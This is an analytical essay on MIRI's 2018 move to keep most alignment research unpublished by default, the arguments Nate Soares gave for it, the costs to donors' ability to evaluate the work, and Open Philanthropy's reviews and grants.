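# Funding MIRI's undisclosed alignment research after 2018

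## MIRI and its research before 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Through the mid-2010s its research was mainly mathematical, and it published most of its results. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results internal, so its donors had to decide whether to fund research they could not read.

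Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose at first was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself. For some years it also ran a popular annual conference. It took its present name in January 2013, and that April its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Nate Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google. He joined the staff the next year and became executive director in June 2015. Yudkowsky stayed on as a senior researcher.

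### Alignment and agent foundations

MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided the problem into three questions: how to build a system that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, how to state good goals precisely enough to give it, and how to build a system that lets its makers fix the mistakes they will make.

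Most AI research tries to make systems able to do more, which people in the field call capabilities work. Soares and Fallenstein worried that someone would build a very powerful system before anyone knew how to make one safe, so they limited their agenda to tools that would help with alignment in particular. But a better theory of reasoning might help people build powerful reasoners as well as safe ones, and by 2017 that possibility was affecting what MIRI chose to publish.

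Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain why they began with theory before anyone had built a generally intelligent machine. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who has the description knows what a practical chess program approximates and can explain why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They conceded that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but argued that this is the wrong order when a mistake could cost lives.

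MIRI called this programme agent foundations. An agent is any system that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them. MIRI's researchers asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes one decision better than another, and how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. They made the most progress on how an agent should reason about questions it has not had time to work out.

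### Logical induction

Most people would give each digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance of being the 10^100th digit of π, as the mathematician Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The digit is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to find it.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true one. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, without having calculated anything. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues tried to define what makes a guess good when the reasoner has not finished the calculation.

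"Logical Induction" uses an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so 50% means 50 cents. A slow theorem-prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. Traders are computer programs that read each day's prices and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

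A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it is consistent with what the prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit.

A lot follows from that one condition. Suppose the reasoner priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit after another. A trader could sell a share each time, collect 30 cents, and pay out a dollar on roughly one digit in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. To avoid exploitation, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Every price must also eventually converge, because if one swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter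 version of the paper, sketches this convergence argument. The full proofs take more care, mainly to keep the trader's losses bounded.

The paper also proves that a program meeting the condition exists. A comment under Yuan's post outlines the construction. The program combines all the efficient traders into one weighted "trading firm" and then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the firm places no orders. If the firm cannot profit, none of the traders in it can. The program is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues described the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

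### Why a published result was still hard to value

The paper is long and technical. Peter (2016), in *Logical Induction*, a post on his investing blog, thought it potentially important but warned that non-mathematicians would struggle with it. Experts could follow it but disagreed about what it had achieved. The computer scientist Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, introduced it as a major 130-page paper and hoped that logicians, economists and AI researchers would read it. In the comments, Matt Leifer called the question it answers a "pseudo problem". He argued that rational people need only refuse bets they believe are sure to lose, so they don't have to know all of mathematics.

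Another dispute concerned the guarantees, most of which hold only "in the limit", after unlimited time. In the discussion beneath *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, one commenter defended the paper, saying that the algorithm was meant only to show that certain standards can be met, and that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit. Another replied that this case was more worrying than most, because no program can calculate how long to wait before a given probability is accurate. Such a program could also mechanically separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which is impossible. The first comment seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to fund AI safety, who needs some reason to expect that a usable version will follow.

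The link to safety was even looser. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gave one example, an AI system that learns what a person wants by watching him play chess. If the system models people as perfect reasoners, it will conclude from his blunders that he wanted to lose. A formal model of limited reasoners might prevent this error, and MIRI was "cautiously optimistic" that the work would help with such problems. A donor could find that plausible and still see many missing steps between a theorem about share prices and a safer machine, steps that the 130-page paper did not supply.

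### What a donor could inspect

Before 2018, donors had plenty of public information about MIRI. It posted its papers, sent out monthly newsletters, and held workshops, some of them introductory. From November 2014 it also ran an online forum for its researchers' unfinished work. It filed the public tax returns required of American charities and compared its budgets with its spending. MIRI (2017) reported costs of about $1.9 million for that year against a forecast of $2.1–2.5 million, and attributed the difference to staff turnover. Donors could also read outside opinions of its research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess recent MIRI papers, and Soares (2016) replied publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

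More unusually, MIRI forecast its own progress each year and then graded itself on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table gives the forecast and result for each area, from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and agents within their environment | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
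| Trusting smarter successors | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Tolerating the makers' errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Specifying good goals | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

The abstract work on reasoning met or beat its forecasts. Work on systems that tolerate their makers' mistakes, which sounds much closer to practical safety, fell well short two years in a row. MIRI deserves some credit for publishing that shortfall and for warning readers in 2018 that merging its categories had made the old forecasts look more accurate than they were. But the researchers graded their own work. The scores also excluded research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, so donors could not use them to judge the part of the programme that was about to grow.

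One donor who first gave to MIRI in 2016 published his reasons. He had read a fraction of MIRI's published output and had talked with its researchers on and off for about three years. He did not fully endorse their approach. No agenda in the field convinced him, so he wanted several to survive. He also noticed that the newer groups working on machine learning were short of people more than money, whereas MIRI had just missed a fundraising target. He thought Open Philanthropy's verdict on MIRI's rate of progress was unfair.

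The rest of his case was his judgement of MIRI's researchers. They had repeatedly failed to get an idea across to him and then succeeded more than a year later. For instance, he had once thought decision theory pretty irrelevant to AI safety, but had since come to see ways it could matter. He took this as a sign that they had sound intuitions they could not yet put into words. He also held the failures against them a little, because he thought natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. In the discussion that followed, someone who had attended a MIRI workshop said they had promised to write up one idea from it but had found this impossible, even though they could easily explain the idea at a party.

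So even while MIRI published freely, this donor relied on conversations that most donors could not have had. Someone giving a few hundred dollars from another country had only the papers, the forum and the self-assigned scores to go on.

### The turn of 2017

MIRI announced a change of plan in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published on 30 April 2017. Its senior staff now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, might arrive sooner than they had expected, although they still gave a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built it by 2035. They planned to spend the year on some new and "very preliminary" research directions and to keep that work private at least until late 2017.

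MIRI gave two reasons for not publishing the new work. The work might help capabilities research, in which case publishing it could bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment. Researchers who knew that nothing would be published could also stop weighing the dangers of each result as they worked. Writing papers takes time too, though MIRI admitted that this time was often well spent. It planned to review the arrangement in the autumn. Soares expected fewer new public results than in the previous two years.

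Donors could only partly infer what the new directions were. On the same day, MIRI (2017) advertised for software engineers to support its research, with a focus on machine learning. This private work was separate from an earlier plan, though the two were easy to confuse. In July 2016, in another of its *New paper* posts, MIRI had promised about half of its research time to a public agenda on aligning machine-learning systems. By the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), two of that agenda's four authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left and a third was on leave, and MIRI said it would do relatively little work on the agenda over the following year.

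By December MIRI was asking donors to pay for an expansion. It wanted to hire about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to reach $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AGI to be fixable after the fact without years of delay, so it hoped to steer developers early towards designs that people could understand and align. It went through its open problems in agent foundations one by one, but said little about the new directions beyond wanting to try out ideas in software, and cautioned that in experiments "most things tried don't work".

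MIRI's privacy about its research did not deter donors. The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, including projected matching funds, against a top target of $1.25 million. This is weak evidence that donors favored secrecy, because MIRI still described the privacy as provisional, the older research was still coming out, and about 30 percent of the total came from one person, Vitalik Buterin, who gave in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

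### Where the money came from

The foundation Open Philanthropy was MIRI's biggest institutional funder in these years. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years as general support, which MIRI could spend as it saw fit (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

Smaller sums came through regranting funds, which pool money from many donors and let a manager or committee choose the recipients. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave MIRI $489,000 in 2018, mainly to make the organisation more efficient and its staff more productive, as MIRI told supporters that September.

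Individuals also gave to MIRI, including the hundreds who answered its yearly appeals and a few cryptocurrency holders. On 30 May 2017, an anonymous Ethereum investor unexpectedly gave MIRI $1.01 million, which MIRI said was its largest single gift until then. The next year a second anonymous Ethereum investor, this one in Canada, gave $1.02 million.

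## The 2018 decision to stop publishing most results

On 22 November 2018, MIRI made the provisional privacy of 2017 a general rule. Soares (2018) announced in a strategy post that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. Several staff members wrote parts of the post, but Soares endorsed all of it.

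### What the policy covered

MIRI's researchers now needed a reason to publish a result, whereas academics ordinarily publish unless they have a reason not to. A harmless result could therefore stay private permanently if nobody expected its publication to do much for safety. Soares gave no timetable for releases and thought that caution might call for "potentially very long delays". MIRI could also release a finding without publishing it, by showing it only to another closed research group or to one it trusted to be careful.

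The policy left room for exceptions. MIRI had just completed *Embedded Agency*, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's introduction to its agent foundations research, and MIRI (2018) told supporters about the policy in a newsletter that also listed several new technical posts. MIRI and a researcher who later joined from an internship at OpenAI agreed that his work would stay public by default.

Even so, MIRI's rule was broad, because it applied by default, before anyone had judged whether a piece of information was dangerous. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later wrote a narrower secrecy policy that covered only direct "infohazards" about AGI capabilities. An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread. Conjecture's policy applied only once staff thought a piece of information was dangerous.

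### What MIRI still told the public

Soares described the private work in outline. It grew out of separate ideas from him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier.

The most ambitious part was a search for new foundations for optimisation, the process of finding whatever best meets some target. MIRI wanted them to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, and much easier to understand. Gradient descent makes many small corrections to a network's parameters, each of which slightly reduces its errors. The finished network may work very well, but nobody designed its inner workings and it is hard to tell what they do. Soares expected an AGI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align. MIRI was not trying to match existing methods for speed or convenience, and Soares said the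 new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could recognise as thinking when they looked inside a system, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It was running experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any that researchers had previously put into software.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each function takes and returns. Type theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and MIRI's researchers often used it to think about their programs. The computer rejects a program that breaks the rules, so researchers find some kinds of mistake quickly. This was one reason MIRI could now use good engineers, where before it had needed a rare type of mathematician. Passing the check is little evidence that the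 idea behind a program is good.

Outsiders could do little more than guess what this description meant. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers use. One reader, Charlie Steiner, tried to imagine an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent. He argued that any system able to recognise cats would be very complicated, whatever method produced it, but suggested that it could perhaps be built from reusable parts, each small enough for a person to think about, with few connections between them. He could not check whether MIRI was doing anything like this.

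Donors could use their opinion of MIRI's published research as a rough guide to the private research. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either, because it approached the same sort of problem from new angles. He also admitted that most people outside MIRI would probably find the new work of academic interest only, and that the case for its importance rested mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. Even a donor with full access would therefore have had to judge the work mainly on arguments. Soares mentioned a solution to one of MIRI's older problems, but it too was unpublished.

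### Deconfusion

Soares called the aim of all this research deconfusion, by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. He was no better a mathematician than they were, but by the age of twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

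His main historical example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could not express in mathematics and could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it, and reduced those pages to three lines. Others could then learn the ideas accurately and build on them. MIRI saw its alignment research as being at Faraday's stage.

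Soares was still confused, for example, about what it means for a system to reason about the real world, which is when some alignment problems seem to begin. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, seems in no danger of taking over the world, however much computing power it gets, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Reasoning about the real world can't require knowing physics, because ancient hunter-gatherers did it perfectly well without physics. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves badly put, and he thought that stating the alignment problem precisely would be half the work of solving it.

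He did not think people needed to clear up any of this to build AGI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It selected for genes that spread, but the resulting humans want things like ice cream and use birth control. Engineers might similarly train a powerful system towards one goal and end up with a system that pursues another.

Deconfusion is awkward to fund even when the researchers publish. Logical induction excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any such theory, and he regarded the theorems mainly as evidence that this had changed. He also complained that such progress tends to sound obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

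### Haste and half-formed ideas

Soares gave several arguments for the policy. He said he was describing how he saw the decision, not trying to prove that any rational person would make it.

One reason was haste. MIRI's staff thought AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and did not know how long they had, so they did not want to spend time writing papers. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) had said that its biggest mistake of the year may have been the time it spent on writing, because it could have written up logical induction more briefly and quickly.

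Being in a hurry is a good reason to skip writing polished papers, but a poor reason to withhold rough notes. In the LessWrong discussion, Donald Hobson suggested that MIRI put its notes online once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through "any rough scraps".

Soares answered that the notes weren't worth much to anyone else. He compared them to Faraday's journal, which he wrote most scientists could skip while they waited for Maxwell's work. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he had never expected them to. When he talked to people who had read MIRI's papers, they had often deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the work, and he concluded that they weren't gaining much from it.

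Soares's comparison with Faraday works against him because, by his own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, most physicists would have lost nothing, but Maxwell would have lacked the work he built on. Soares did invite outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch or apply for a job, but that helps only if the right person already suspects that MIRI's unpublished research contains something useful.

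In 2016, MIRI had seen more value in sharing early ideas, which it said might draw other researchers towards safety or towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. By 2018 it had largely given up trying to influence the field. Soares thought that most people worried about AGI were already doing some form of outreach, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem. A donor who accepted that division of labour would see a smaller loss, but still some loss, in keeping early ideas private.

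### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI had already worried in 2017 that its research might help someone build AGI sooner. Soares now used two pieces of mathematics to explain when research would have that effect.

One example was interval arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal places. It stores the square root of 2 as 1.414, which is slightly too low, and the user can't tell from the answer how large the error is. With interval arithmetic, the computer stores two bounds, 1.414 and 1.415, and the true value must lie between them. For the square root of 3, it stores 1.732 and 1.733. Adding the lower bounds and then the upper bounds shows that the sum of the two roots lies between 3.146 and 3.148. This method takes more computation than usual and improves only reliability, so nobody can use it to make a computer faster. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights about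 alignment were like this, MIRI ought to spread them as widely as possible.

His other example was probability theory. Researchers relied heavily on probability and statistics when they discovered machine learning, and they still use them to understand their algorithms. But probability theory by itself doesn't enable anyone to sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a working image classifier without thinking about it much. Such an insight looks harmless when it is new and contributes to powerful technology much later, through steps nobody could have predicted. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might well be like this, in which case it was "much less clear" that publishing it widely would do good.

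Soares also conceded that this danger matters less if AGI is near. If the deep learning of 2018 was already very close to AGI, other researchers would not have time to use MIRI's theories to build more capable machines. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Given the concession, the worry about capabilities conflicts with the argument from haste. MIRI had the most reason to hurry if AGI was near, but then it had the least reason to hide its results. If AGI was decades away, it had good reason to hide them but also more time to explain them to people it trusted. Someone unsure of the date can reasonably give some weight to both arguments, as Soares did, but not full weight to both.

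It may also seem odd to call the same ideas too raw to be useful and too dangerous to share. Soares could reply that they were useless at the time but might be dangerous in five or ten years, though alignment researchers would have those same years to put them to use. To show that publication would do harm on balance, he needed to argue that the ideas would help people building AI more than people trying to make it safe. That is plausible, because many more people were building AI, but he did not make the comparison.

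The standard of proof was also demanding. Soares described many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and said it was very hard to predict where a given insight would lead. If so, MIRI could rarely prove an insight harmless, and the exceptions would depend on its researchers' judgement.

A donor who thinks MIRI's research is promising enough to fund has to take the danger of its results at least somewhat seriously, even if they think the research will probably come to nothing. The donation does good mainly if the research succeeds, which is also when the results might be dangerous.

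### Researchers who censor themselves

Soares also put a lot of weight on how worrying about capabilities affected MIRI's own staff, which MIRI had touched on in 2017. Researchers who know that an idea might be dangerous, and that they will be expected to share it, may avoid having it. He said that many at MIRI, including himself, did this, and that the ideas they avoided might include most of the insights they were looking for. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and wait to consider whether it was dangerous until someone proposed releasing it. Soares thought this helped even when the fears turned out to be "paranoid or silly".

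His evidence came from closed retreats and rooms, where everybody knew that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. David Manheim, another reader of Bensinger's post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because it might give ideas to bad actors. He agreed that keeping what you think about separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

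I would expect most people who have ever written for a critical audience to find this believable.

Soares's reports are weak evidence for a permanent policy, though. He gave no figures and no example of an idea that privacy had made possible, and the people reporting the benefit had chosen the method themselves. A retreat also removes email, meetings and visitors, any of which might explain the better thinking. A group can also hold a private retreat and still publish most of the results. Soares would probably answer that researchers relax only if they are confident that their ideas will stay private, but his reports don't show how strong a promise of privacy they need.

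MIRI's secrecy also applied between colleagues. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled that many researchers had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. This is one person's recollection of the period before the 2018 announcement, but such a rule takes away some of the freedom that secrecy was meant to give researchers.

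### Working without an audience

Soares cited focus as another benefit, though he didn't consider it a major reason by itself. He wrote that people spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others, and notice this only when they spend a long time in a closed room. He pointed out that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that many startup founders like to work in "stealth mode" before they launch a product.

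In the LessWrong discussion, Ben Pace called this part "trivially correct". He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working in isolation from 1945 to 1948 gave him confidence in his own way of doing mathematics. Many of Grothendieck's contemporaries had seemed more brilliant to him, but he thought they had stayed within limits set by others.

Stories like this come from people for whom isolation worked. There are few accounts of people who spent three years alone and came back with nothing, so it is hard to know how well the method works on average. The comparison with start-ups is also imperfect, because a company in stealth mode eventually launches and customers can then judge its product, while MIRI had set no date for releasing its research.

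### Which arguments depend on danger

Only the worry about capabilities requires that MIRI's results might be dangerous. The argument about self-censorship requires only that researchers fear they might be. The arguments about haste, focus and the low value of half-formed ideas would apply equally to a group doing harmless research in pure mathematics.

The secrecy gave donors poor evidence of whether MIRI's research was succeeding or failing. MIRI would have had most of the same reasons to keep quiet whether it had found something powerful or very little. And because most results were withheld by default, donors couldn't infer that a result was important from the fact that it was unpublished.

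In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee wrote that the organization had adopted closed-by-default research out of fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, and did not mention the other reasons. If that fear was the deciding reason, the policy rested mainly on the argument that Soares had said would weaken if AGI was near.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

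- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the help they might have had from MIRI's insights as they appeared.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
- It would have more trouble raising money, because prospective donors would find it harder to know "whether our work is worth supporting".
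- It would have to bear the practical and social costs of keeping secrets.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to make up for the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing outside researchers, because he thought few of them were using the work. MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks "in full".

The new policy made MIRI harder to evaluate even for donors who couldn't follow its mathematics. In the 2016 question session, someone had asked how a person with only college mathematics should evaluate MIRI. MIRI answered that there was no simple method and suggested collecting many separate pieces of indirect evidence. It offered some, including unfavourable ones. A leading AI conference had accepted one of its papers, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to logical induction,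 and no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory. Nearly all of this evidence depended on experts having read MIRI's work. Donors who couldn't judge the research themselves had relied on those experts' opinions, and the experts would now have much less to read.

Donors also lost a way to judge MIRI by its own standards. In 2015, Soares named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In 2016, he added that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if it had produced nothing of the calibre of logical induction in that time. The public could check whether MIRI met these standards, but it could not apply a similar test to the new research directions because it knew neither the problems nor the results.

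Soares said that these costs were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best, now that other groups had taken it up after a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Money was also less of a constraint, though it remained one to some extent. The successful 2017 fundraiser must have helped, so donors who had formed their opinion of MIRI while it was publishing were, in effect, funding its move away from publication. Within a week of the announcement, MIRI opened its 2018 fundraiser, with three matching campaigns timed around Giving Tuesday.

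### Earlier cases of secrecy

MIRI was cautious about releasing results long before it had a formal policy. Salamon recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it contained only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. MIRI had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices or run copies of it.

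After the review, MIRI published the logical induction paper in September 2016. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it. This is the clearest case that outsiders can examine, and nothing bad had visibly happened by then. Two years is a short time compared with the probability theory example, and Soares would not have taken this as proof that the caution was pointless. But it does suggest that MIRI's researchers tended to worry about results that other people would have found harmless.

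By contrast, a donor who reviewed AI safety organisations each year knew of at least one older result that, to his knowledge, MIRI had never released. MIRI had decided not to publish it in 2010, for similar reasons, and he wondered whether everyone had simply forgotten about it. This is a risk of keeping results private by default, because MIRI can decide to release a result only if someone remembers it and thinks it worth reviewing.

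### First reactions

Commenters on Bensinger's post were mostly sympathetic, including some who expected the policy to hurt them. Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout) was planning a dissertation on AI systems with deliberately limited effects on the world. He said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had about some new kind of optimisation, but he understood the decision and thought it might be for the best. Hobson was more concerned about people who had not yet entered the field. If AGI was far off, he argued, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were still students, and a student who could read MIRI's current work would enter the field having thought along the right lines for years.

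Pace thought the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building up a field of alignment research, but he supported it because MIRI had said plainly that it was no longer pursuing either. Another commenter, rk, asked whether one could support both MIRI and researchers such as Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who hoped to align AI built with roughly the methods then in use. Pace thought one could, because it was possible to be cautious about sharing fundamental insights into intelligence and still publish safety work that applied only to existing kinds of system.

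John Maxwell, who liked the idea of deconfusion, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" for two things that had little in common. In machine learning, he pointed out, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for what an agent does when it changes the world to suit its preferences. MIRI had just said it would get less outside criticism of this kind, and Maxwell could offer his only because Soares had used the word in public.

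Maxwell also argued for having several independent safety teams. He cited a description of NASA giving three teams the same specification and letting their programs vote, on the theory that all three were unlikely to have a bug in the same place. On this view, some duplicated work is useful. But the benefit comes from comparing the answers, so somebody has to be able to see them all.

In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI research. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

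## Open Philanthropy: large grants set by a committee

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020, roughly 70 percent of it after MIRI stopped publishing most results. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers read MIRI's papers closely and explained their decision at length. By 2019, a committee was setting the amounts by averaging its members' votes, and Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences explaining each grant.

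### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour results by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire was likely to contribute much.

One paper concerned proof-checking software that can reason about software like itself. The other results, including logical induction, dealt with uncertainty about mathematical statements. Soares explained that two of those papers mattered mainly as a pair. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. A paper on online learning (predicting outcomes one by one as they arrive) gave a method that respects statistical patterns, so that a distant digit of π is assigned the same probability of being a 5 as a 3. The simple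 versions of the two methods were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, did the internal reviews. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the external reviews of papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

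No outsider reviewed logical induction itself, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw it, in a presentation. Open Philanthropy had thus judged at least one private MIRI result two years before MIRI made privacy its default.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the proof-checking paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. One reviewer of the online-learning paper wrote that its conclusions "add very little to what is already known". Another found several problems in its proofs, and MIRI posted clarifications in response. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" liked the general area but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer admitted reading their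 papers carelessly.

An internal reviewer of the same paper questioned whether it had much to do with safety. A reasoner that meets the paper's standard is guaranteed to exploit certain patterns eventually, given unlimited time. But a system that misses those patterns may still be safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. A system that meets the standard could be certain of something it had never proved, so long as it would correct itself with more computation. The reviewer cared about whether a particular system was behaving reasonably, and pointed to research on Q-learning, a common way of training a system with rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had recently found a version that corrects this. Soares agreed that this kind of research was worth doing, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

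Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. This annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. The donor who had called the verdict unfair thought it gave too little credit for framing the problems, since solving them is sometimes easy after that. A defender of MIRI added that the proof in the online-learning paper had taken less than a week, and that the real achievement was how the main author had come to understand the problem. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before the reviews began. He expected the ideas that ended up in a safe AI to be so simple that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that."

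MIRI had also warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares put a 60 percent chance on a "meh" from the outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence", with 20 percent each for good and bad. If MIRI was right, the reviews gave Open Philanthropy very little evidence about its progress. But researchers with weak results would also find this belief convenient. Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously enough to publish it, but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

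### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations. It also concluded, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund, but its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget.

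Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it distrusted its own verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess this work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI had also been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had helped several useful researchers get started. Open Philanthropy thought the field benefited from having some people who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also thought MIRI deserved some payment for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

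Most of these reasons had little to do with the papers and would largely hold for an organisation that published nothing. This helps explain how Open Philanthropy could later fund private research without publicly changing its argument.

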